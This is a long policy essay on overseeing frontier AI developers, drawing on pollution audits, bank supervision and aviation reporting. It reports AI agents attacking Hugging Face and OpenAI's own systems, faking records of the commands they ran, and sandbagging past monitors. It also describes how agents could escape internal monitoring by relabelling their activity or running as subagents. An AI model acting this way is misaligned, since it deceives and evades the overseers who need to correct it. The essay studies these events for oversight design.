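There is no public evidence that any developer or researcher disclosed less because of the June order. Anthropic instead promised afterward to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also launched a program through which outside researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic made these promises when it had just lost access to its newest products and wanted to avoid losing access again, so they don't establish how much it has shared since. Still, they are what we would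 expect from a firm that sees openness with the reviewer as the way to stay on the market.

OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on June 26 after discussions with the administration, according to the senators' letter. The company may have spoken openly and accepted advice, or it may have feared an order like the one Anthropic had received. The senators don't say in the letter what OpenAI told officials or whether it would have told them the same a month earlier.

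The order tests the theory only indirectly, because the decisive finding came from another company. Anthropic could not have prevented the order by keeping its own results secret. If anything, the episode gives developers less reason to hide flaws, since a developer that hides one may still lose its model when somebody else finds it. An outside researcher who depends on a developer for access or income might hesitate to report a minor flaw if doing so could take the model away from all its users, while a competitor might be especially eager to report it. Amazon also develops AI models, but nothing in these accounts shows that rivalry influenced its decision.

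Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale takes into account:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

If the government adopted such a scale and acted only on serious cases, a developer would have less to fear from a long list of minor flaws and could tell researchers in advance which findings might lead to an order. But a developer that scored jailbreaks of its own models would have a reason to score them low, just as a bank has a reason to underestimate its risk.

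### A review without a veto

In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned was low. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The concern is greatest for models that a company relies on heavily in its own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that such a model might be able to manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

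METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

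Anthropic therefore gave METR, an outside reviewer, unfavorable material that it had not given the public, and METR was free to publish its criticism. METR could not block a model, so this is one clear case of candor without a veto. In the antidepressant trials, the FDA likewise received unfavorable results that journal readers never saw, although the FDA could block the drugs. In both cases, the reviewer's access to the evidence seems to have mattered a great deal, whether or not it had a veto. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples from the public, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favorable an impression.

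One review can't show what Anthropic would have done if METR could have stopped a release. The company might have withheld the examples, or it might have done more work to fill the gaps before the review. METR's main criticism was that the evidence was inadequate. An advisory reviewer can only publish that opinion and hope the company responds, but a reviewer with a veto and a strict rule about missing evidence could have insisted on better evidence.

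Candor with a reviewer also depends on what employees are willing to write down. Homewood and colleagues argued in 2025 that outside review could lead employees to censor themselves, but they did not measure how often this happens. Self-censorship is plausible, given how companies changed their tax reserves when the IRS started asking about them. But employees may also write more if the record could later show that they gave a warning.

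Anthropic has since restricted who can read the most sensitive conclusions in its Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete reports. Since July 8, 2026, the company has had to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and its own growth, and did not connect the change with the June order. The same update requires it to tell the public, in general terms, when it removes something from a report.

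A smaller audience might make authors more frank, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to notice an omission. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher would need a second source on what employees believed when they wrote a report, such as confidential interviews from that time. Towery could detect the doubts missing from corporate tax accounts only because tax returns provided a second source.

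## Can the testing be taken out of the developer's hands?

A reviewer that doubts a developer's results can have someone else run or repeat the tests. An outside tester has less reason to make the model look good, unless the developer chooses the tester, pays for the work or decides what the tester may see. The best evidence on how much a tester's independence matters comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

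### Auditors that the firm can't choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution control board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The board could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, so an honest report could cost a plant far more than the audit did. The board could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

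Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited without warning and repeated 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

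Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from a more honest set of auditors.

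The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeated readings or the accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence, from outside the random comparison, that the accuracy pay helped. They also think the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have a reason to invent them.

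This is encouraging for an external veto. The plants faced serious penalties under both systems, and better auditing led them to pollute less. They also didn't respond by avoiding audits. About 70 percent of the plants under the new system submitted an audit each year, compared with 74 percent of the others in the first year and 64 percent in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant.

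But a second team can measure pollution at the same pipe with the same equipment, whereas a second team testing an AI model may get a different answer because it is better or worse at eliciting the model's capabilities. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so random assignment would offer little choice and might send the wrong experts. Paying evaluators from a common fund would be easier. Under the White House accord, the six companies will hire their own auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Both arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one, although a large audit firm may have more reputation to lose than Gujarat's auditors did.

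### Required tests, registered plans and minimum effort

The simplest proposal for AI is to list certain tests and forbid the release of any model that hasn't undergone them. This addresses the fear that developers will test less, because skipping a listed test would block release. It does little to change how hard the developer tries, what staff write down or how they describe the result. A developer could also use the untested model internally unless the rule covered that too. Someone would have to enforce the rule. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they filed no audit, but each year roughly three in ten of the plants in the experiment filed none. Some of those had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

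A second proposal is for developers to register their test plans with the reviewer before they know the results. In the first section's biology example, the plan could name the expert questions, the tools, the number of attempts and the 65 percent line. It could also set a stopping rule, such as stopping after three days of work that add less than one point to the score. The score was still rising when work stopped at 64, so staff would have had to continue or tell the reviewer they had stopped early.

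Registration mainly addresses favorable reporting, as it may have done in the heart-disease trials, because the developer can't switch to a more favorable measure without the reviewer noticing. It also leaves a record of tests that staff planned and then dropped. But a developer could privately try several tests first and register the one that its model was likely to fail. Requiring developers to register the plan before training ends would make this harder, but staff would have to guess what the model will be able to do. Some plans would need changing for good reasons, so the reviewer would have to judge the changes.

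A minimum standard of elicitation addresses the quality of a test. It might require a copy of the model without its trained refusals, the tools a real attacker would have, several attempts at each question and a set number of hours of expert work. This would limit how much a developer could gain from a weak test, as in the earlier worked example. But elicitation methods improve quickly, and a developer that fears the result has no reason to do more than the minimum.

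A reviewer could avoid some of this by testing the outcome. Suppose it gave an independent team two weeks to raise the developer's score and rejected the evidence if the team gained more than five points. The developer would want to find those points first. It wouldn't need to know which methods the team would use, so the standard would stay useful as methods changed. But the standard would require an outside team with enough skill, time and access to do better than the developer's own staff.

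### When outsiders run the tests

If the reviewer runs the tests itself, the developer can't skip them or choose how to describe the results. The reviewer can also keep its questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. But the tests can't reveal doubts that staff never wrote down or decisions made before the reviewer received the model. The results also depend on what the developer lets the reviewer do and for how long.

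Until recently, most outside testers had little of either. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they follow the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software a difficult test needs or rerun tests that failed. As a result, they are more likely to miss dangers than to exaggerate them.

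The January paper also sorts access into three levels, which its authors believe match the standards in the Code:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Basic facts, such as the topics left out of its training data |
| AL2 | Also give it further training and see some of its internal workings | More detail, such as how the developer ran its own tests |
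| AL3 | Examine and alter all of its internal workings | Nearly everything, including full internal test reports |

Further training is especially useful for finding hidden abilities, because a model that refuses or fails a task when testers only ask questions may succeed after a small amount of training on similar tasks. Deeper access also offers some protection against a model that underperforms on purpose. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform on tests, could evade even monitors built to detect this.

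Giving reviewers longer and deeper access takes up the developer's staff time, increases the risk of leaks and may delay a release. A model can also change so much during a 20-day review that the reviewer tests a different version from the one customers receive. A developer can therefore have honest reasons to refuse access, and a reviewer can't easily tell such a refusal from one meant to hide a bad result.

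Access seems to have improved since those one-week reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and other nonpublic information. They also let METR publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. METR had no veto over the four companies, so this doesn't show what they would have shared with a body that could stop a release.

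### Unannounced checks and later re-testing

In Gujarat, plants knew when their auditors were coming. A plant could run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit, and even an honest auditor would then record a low reading. Only the repeat visits were unannounced. The leaked inspection lists gave KPMG's staff similar advance notice.

Surprise visits make it harder for a company to tidy its records beforehand. They also let a reviewer see how the company uses its models day to day, including any it quietly started using before asking for approval. International nuclear inspectors and food safety officials routinely make unannounced checks. At an AI company, though, a visitor may need security vetting, a company laptop and an escort, and staff might have to pause an expensive training run. Charnock and colleagues think that surprise adds little where the developer couldn't easily change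 the evidence.

Re-testing models after release works more like Gujarat's repeated readings. A developer that stopped its tests early would know somebody else might continue them. Re-testing raises the chance of catching a missed danger, so the penalty for each proven case can be smaller. It also makes a misleading report riskier for the developer, because the reviewer can compare the report with new results.

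For the comparison to be fair, the developer must keep the original version available. Otherwise it could blame the problem on a later update. If a method invented in November reveals an ability that a developer missed in March, the public needs to know, but the result doesn't prove that the March test was careless. To judge the original test fairly, a reviewer could repeat it with the methods available in March before trying the new ones. By the time of the re-test, the public may already have been using a dangerous model for months. Re-testing only released models would also miss any that the developer kept for internal use.

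### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment combines several of these approaches. Outside evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, can use its systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as employees who do comparable work can. Charnock and colleagues studied the first two such assessments of frontier developers and set out how future ones might work.

In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The system watched only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring if somebody, or the agent itself, changed a single setting to relabel its activity. Because of a bug, the system also missed everything done by subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do parts of a task. The AI models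 that did the monitoring were reliably fooled by simple tricks, even when METR warned them about the attack.

Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours after METR found it. METR thought someone without detailed knowledge of the company's systems would have been very unlikely to notice the labeling flaw. It found these vulnerabilities by testing the systems directly, so it didn't depend on Anthropic to know about them or admit to them. That is a large advantage over a reviewer who can only ask for reports, since even a candid company can't report a flaw it hasn't noticed. But the exercise was small, and METR's public report doesn't mention any test of whether staff acted on the alarms the system did raise.

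The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the evaluators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

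OpenAI's willingness to supply more records is good evidence of candor without a veto. But the limits were considerable:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs during training in May and the agents' later break-in to its own systems.
- The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.
- The evaluators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
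- OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The report's scope matters more than what was removed, because an accurate report on two and a half weeks can't show what the company should have noticed in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covered the events before and after the attack, but METR hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't check its claims. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the arrangement to an aircraft maker limiting the investigation of a crash. Fortune called for a regulator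 that could force companies to hand over evidence.

The evaluators also depended on OpenAI's technology to read the agents' records. Many records were millions of words or word fragments long, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much of the reading. Some copies of this model had taken part in the incident. METR found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

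METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and still needed OpenAI's cooperation. Its staff knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This suggests that independent funding isn't enough if evaluators still need an invitation. Gujarat's new system took the choice of auditor away from the plant as well.

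Companies still invite evaluators in. METR reports that in October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Who decides when evaluators come and what they see?

A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks in the company's offices and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access. Where nobody can yet provide a continuous presence, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews, although a company can prepare for those if it knows the date.

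Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they are checking. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having evaluators based elsewhere review their findings. Evaluators on site can also look in the wrong place, as the 65 or so examiners stationed at JPMorgan did in the case of the London Whale trading losses.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should see whatever the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The developer should grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. Evaluators could then compare a document's claims with what staff tell them and with how the system behaves. For example, a reviewer who received only OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal activity would have had little reason to worry,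 even though one of OpenAI's main types of monitor wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Embedded evaluators also have the best chance of hearing about the engineer's hunch in the biology example, because they can talk to the engineer. Employees sometimes tell visitors things informally that they wouldn't put in writing or raise with a manager. But they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of the evaluators' sight. A veto could make this worse if staff thought a casual remark might stop a release. Nobody has yet run an embedded assessment at a frontier developer under those conditions.

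The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. It also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade more companies to take part, but when a developer used the clause, the public would learn only that a review had taken place, and the unpublished reviews would probably include the worst ones.

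Charnock and colleagues want evaluators who find something serious to tell a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate. They would add a government body for the most serious unresolved cases, but recognize that this could make companies less willing to volunteer. If the law required embedded assessments, companies could no longer refuse them but could still cooperate as little as the law allowed.

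### How sure can an auditor be?

Even a good audit leaves some chance that the company has deceived the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which the paper considered the highest reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

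They did not think the top two levels were technically or organizationally feasible yet. If they are right, a reviewer with a veto would for now have to decide knowing that a determined developer might have misled it, which is a reason to be cautious about how much a pass means. The audits could still be useful, since most of the behavior people worry about, such as stopping a test early, falls well short of elaborate deception.

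Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They say auditors should be able to set their own measures of success instead of checking the company's choices. A separate body, modeled on the one that inspects American financial auditors, would oversee the auditors. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the Gujarat results support their concern about who chooses and pays the auditor.

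### Catching a developer that games its tests

In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit, perhaps because auditors thought a reading barely within the limit would look more believable than a very low one. A reviewer of AI models could look for a similar cluster of scores just under a capability threshold.

With so few frontier models each year, a cluster of results just below the threshold would be hard to tell from chance. Suppose each of five developers tests four models a year, and an honest result has a 10 percent chance of falling just below the threshold. If the reviewer investigates every developer with two or more such results in a year, then even if all five are honest, it will investigate at least one of them in about 24 percent of years. A dishonest developer whose results fall there half the time would still avoid investigation in almost one year out of three.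 Waiting for more data would reduce both errors, but by then the models in question would be old.

AI models also become more capable over time, so a developer whose models are approaching a threshold may honestly report several near misses in a row. The Gujarat researchers had data from hundreds of plants, with several pollutants at each and a second measurement to check against. When there are only a few AI scores, a near miss is a good reason to examine that test more closely, but it is weak evidence of cheating.

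Comparing the developer's score with an outsider's score on the same model is more direct. But if two teams each use their own set of 200 questions and the true score is around 64 percent, their results have to differ by more than nine points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison would probably reveal a developer that had stopped at 52 when it could have reached 64. It couldn't show whether the true score was 64 or 66, although the threshold of 65 lies between them. With 1,000 questions each, a difference of a little over four points would be enough, and using the same questions would lower that further.

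If outsiders with less time get a higher score than the developer did, the developer should explain why. A lower score doesn't confirm that the developer did its best, because it could be expected from the outsiders' shorter preparation.

The most useful check may be to compare the number of tests a developer starts with the number it reports, because this can work on a single model. If computer records show that staff started 14 tests but the developer reported only 11, the reviewer can ask what happened to the other three. The reviewer would then know that the developer had evidence, which was the condition most likely to fail in the argument that silence counts as bad news. The reviewer would need the computer records themselves, because a list compiled by the developer could leave out the same three tests.

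Missing results can have innocent causes, because programs crash and staff abandon tests that don't work. METR estimated that its records from OpenAI lacked almost 10 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board, partly because the computing environments had restarted. In about 7 percent of the records METR did have, agents had made it look as though they had run commands other than the ones they actually ran, although METR found only small experiments of this kind.

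The reviewer also has to define what counts as a test. An engineer who tries 20 biology questions on a new model may think of it as ordinary debugging, even if alarming answers lead the company to register a different test the next day. A rule could count every run that uses a listed set of dangerous questions as a test, whatever the staff call it, but the developer could still try similar questions that aren't on the list.

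## Can candor be protected while the veto stays?

Outside testers can learn a lot about a model without the developer's help, but a reviewer can learn about an engineer's unrecorded doubts only if the engineer shares them. American bank regulators have long tried to get frank answers from firms they can punish, largely by keeping the conversations secret.

### The bargain in bank supervision

Bank examiners can read a bank's loan files and internal reports and question its staff. If they find that the bank is taking dangerous risks, its regulator can order it to change its practices, fine it, remove its managers or end its deposit insurance, which would soon force it to close. In return, the bank's examination records are kept confidential. Under OCC rules quoted in Dorsey & Whitney's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017), these records belong to the agency, and the bank may not disclose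 them without its written permission. In 1997, the OCC even directed a bank not to give a judge 12 years of examination reports for private inspection.

The usual legal defense of this secrecy comes from the D.C. Circuit's *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders had accused Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, of misleading investors about how badly a New England property slump had damaged its loans. They wanted the regulators' examination reports and the examiners' notes of interviews with bank staff.

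The appeals court reasoned that supervision is a continuous, informal conversation that "calls for adjustment, not adjudication." Formal penalties were rare. In 1991, the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders while supervising about 3,800 national banks. Banks and examiners settled most other problems by talking, and the court thought neither side would be as frank if outsiders could obtain what they said. A lower court had ordered disclosure largely because the regulators had already sent the reports to the bank. The appeals court called this a mistake, since a bank has to read the criticism to respond to it.

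The privilege covers the agency's opinions and recommendations. It does not cover purely factual material, so the court upheld an order to hand over the factual parts of the interview notes. A judge can still order the opinions released after weighing, among other things, how relevant they are, whether other evidence exists and whether disclosure would make officials timid.

In the first section's biology example, a reviewer's notes might record both the score of 64 and the engineer's hunch that another week of work would take it past 65. A court that followed this decision would probably release the score. It might also release the hunch, which is an opinion, but the engineer's and not the agency's. The privilege therefore protects frank officials better than frank employees. The court that made the decision also had no measurements of how much less banks would say without the privilege.

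The privilege is less dependable because Congress never wrote it into a statute. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* explains that federal courts apply it in cases about federal law but look to state law in many others. In one Kentucky case, a court found that state law did not protect the examination records of two federal regulators, although it vacated the decision after the parties settled. By contrast, a federal statute protects the reports banks file about suspicious transactions, and courts shield those in both kinds of case. If Congress wanted AI developers to rely on a promise of confidentiality, it would have to include that promise in the law that created the reviewer.

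Another law, section 1828(x), covers documents that were already privileged before the examiner saw them. If a bank shows an examiner an email from its lawyer, it can still withhold the email from someone who sues it later. Outside banking, most courts hold that a company gives up the privilege when it hands such a document to the government, according to the law firm K&L Gates. Bank regulators also claim the power to demand privileged documents, but *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes that claim.

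A similar law for AI would be valuable and have few drawbacks. If a reviewer with these powers had supervised Meta, it might have read the messages in which lawyers advised researchers to limit or remove their findings about teenagers. Meta would have had less reason to resist, because showing the messages to the reviewer would not have given plaintiffs access to them. The plaintiffs would have lost little, since they had no right to properly privileged documents anyway.

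### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had this kind of confidential relationship with the Federal Reserve until March 2023, when it became the third-largest bank failure in American history by nominal assets. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, examines what went wrong.

The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years by serving technology companies and start-ups. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it ignore those losses as long as it didn't sell the bonds. At the end of the year it reported $15 billion of equity, which would have been about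 minus $3 billion at market prices. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The examiners had confidential access, and very little of this was hidden from them. Bank analysts knew about the bond losses from public accounts. The examiners also knew that the bank had failed its own test of whether it could survive a month of withdrawals, but they seem to have accepted management's explanation that the shortfall was merely operational. When the bank's models gave unfavorable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions rather than its practices. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, but the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly.

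One failure can't show that the bargain works badly in general. As Tarullo notes, outsiders rarely hear about the banks that supervisors saved, and decisions look worse to people who know the outcome. Studies of larger groups of banks suggest that supervision has on the whole made banks safer.

Tarullo's stronger argument is that secrecy hides the supervisors' mistakes as well as the banks'. A bank that thinks an examiner is too strict can complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress, but when an examiner is too lenient, the public usually finds out only after a failure. An agency's leaders can also relax supervision without changing any published rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation." Publishing more of the examiners' findings would help only partly, because many failures come from problems examiners never noticed, and examiners might move their criticism into informal, unpublished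 conversations.

Since 1991, an inspector general has had to review each bank failure that causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund. A law for AI could similarly require an independent review after a serious incident, to be published once the security risk had passed. That would keep everyday conversations private and eventually let the public judge the reviewer. But people would know that somebody might read their words later, and the reviews would still miss dangerous decisions that happened to turn out well.

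### Supervision since 2025

American regulators drew a different lesson from SVB. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, notes in *Modernizing financial regulation* that the bank had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. In June 2026 testimony summarized in Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026), she said many past findings at banks had concerned procedures or documentation. She wants examiners to focus on material financial risks.

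In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a rule along these lines. Under the rule, a bank's practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and either has caused or is likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, or poses a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). This is the first binding definition of the term. The Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) compares the two. Consumer Finance Monitor expects examiners will have to tie each finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, and a faulty procedure alone will no longer be enough.

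Other changes have reduced the scrutiny itself. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are "deficient." About 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024, according to Campbell's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (2026). The new rating system could explain much of that rise.

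Tarullo agrees with Bowman that SVB's examiners paid too much attention to how the bank managed its liquidity risk and too little to the risk itself. But he considers the new focus badly misguided. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the procedures that examiners now neglect include checks on the models banks use to measure their own risk.

The question would be more serious for AI, where incomplete test records may be the only early sign of a problem. A reviewer that had to show a material danger before objecting to missing records would often be unable to, because the evidence would have been in those records. Requiring too much documentation could also be a mistake. The Leap Blog (2026) warns that if regulators demand more documentation of the AI that banks use, banks will choose models that are easy to document over those that suit them best. AI developers might likewise choose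 tests that produce tidy records.

### Supervising AI developers like banks

Some scholars want governments to supervise frontier developers in a similar way. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that governments should give officials this combination of access and discretion only where no other form of regulation would work, where supervision could work, and where the goal is important enough to justify the risk of giving them so much freedom. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

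The comparison with banks supports part of the case. As Tarullo explains, nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failure, so the rules rely on substitutes such as capital, and banks learn to work around them. International rules at first required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, and banks began to offer many that lasted just under a year. Regulators need someone inside a bank to notice such workarounds promptly. AI rules also depend on substitutes, such as test scores and the amount of computing used in training.

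Whether supervision could work is less clear. Tarullo worries about examiners' incentives. An agency's leaders set priorities, which over time become a checklist. An examiner who completes the checklist is safe from criticism, but one who pursues an unexpected problem may run short of time or lose standing when a superior rejects the idea. An engineer could therefore confide a doubt to an examiner, and the examiner could leave it out of the report for much the same reasons the engineer's manager would.

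The small number of frontier developers is an advantage here. For the eight most important American banks, the Federal Reserve set up committees where examiners can raise half-formed concerns with economists and colleagues who supervise other banks, though Tarullo has heard that even this program had become somewhat rigid. He thinks doing the same for thousands of banks would take too many skilled people. A government could more easily do it for six or eight AI companies.

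The reviewer also has to keep the information safe. In July 2026, bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive examination data, partly by reading it at the bank, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if the data was compromised. Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that this promise appears in an unenforceable memo, while a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. An AI developer would have even more to lose from a leak, since a thief could use a stolen model immediately.

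### When the Supreme Court refused a privilege

In United States v. Arthur Young (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected much the same argument about candor. The IRS was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and wanted papers in which the company's auditor, Arthur Young, had assessed the weak points in its tax positions. An appeals court had protected the papers because it feared that companies would otherwise stop speaking openly to their auditors.

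The Supreme Court saw an auditor as a public watchdog, with duties to investors that a company's lawyer doesn't have. It also thought companies would keep talking to their auditors, because an auditor who believes a client is withholding information can't give its accounts a clean opinion, and few managers would risk that to protect a doubtful tax deduction. In effect, the Court was relying on a missing-evidence rule, which a reviewer with a veto could also use.

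Later evidence on corporate tax suggests that the Court was too confident. When companies had to list their doubtful positions for the IRS, some probably stopped recording real doubts, and their auditors still accepted the accounts. An auditor can refuse a clean opinion only after noticing that something is missing. After winning in court, the IRS also adopted a policy of asking for these papers only in unusual circumstances, so companies kept much of the confidentiality that the Court had refused to guarantee.

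The two court decisions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they involve keeping information from different parties. Bank examiners already receive the information, and their privilege mainly keeps it from people who sue the bank. Amerada Hess's auditor wanted to keep information from the government itself. An AI law could follow both decisions by giving the reviewer everything and restricting what private litigants can obtain from the reviewer. The main drawback is that people harmed by a model might never learn that the reviewer had warned the developer about the danger. An exception for cases of serious harm would help them but would weaken the promise of confidentiality in the cases that worry developers most.

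### Rewards for reporting

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

The FAA began collecting reports of such incidents, but many pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares the information, and the FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. The FAA also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although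 it can still record the violation. People have since filed well over a million reports.

This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a body that has no power over them. It doesn't show what share of their mistakes they report, because nobody counts the unreported ones. The system also protects individuals, whose errors are usually small and common, and a report of a misheard altitude is still useful when it's anonymous. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so even if a report were anonymous, everyone might guess which company had reported that its model broke into another firm's servers.

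In 1991, the EPA offered chemical companies an amnesty that set reduced, fixed fines for old studies they should already have reported, with a limit of $1 million per company. Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies. This complicates Wagner's account of firms that avoided learning about their products, because these firms had done the research and kept it to themselves. An amnesty can recover only research that has already been done. Companies that come to expect amnesties also have a reason to delay reporting until the next one.

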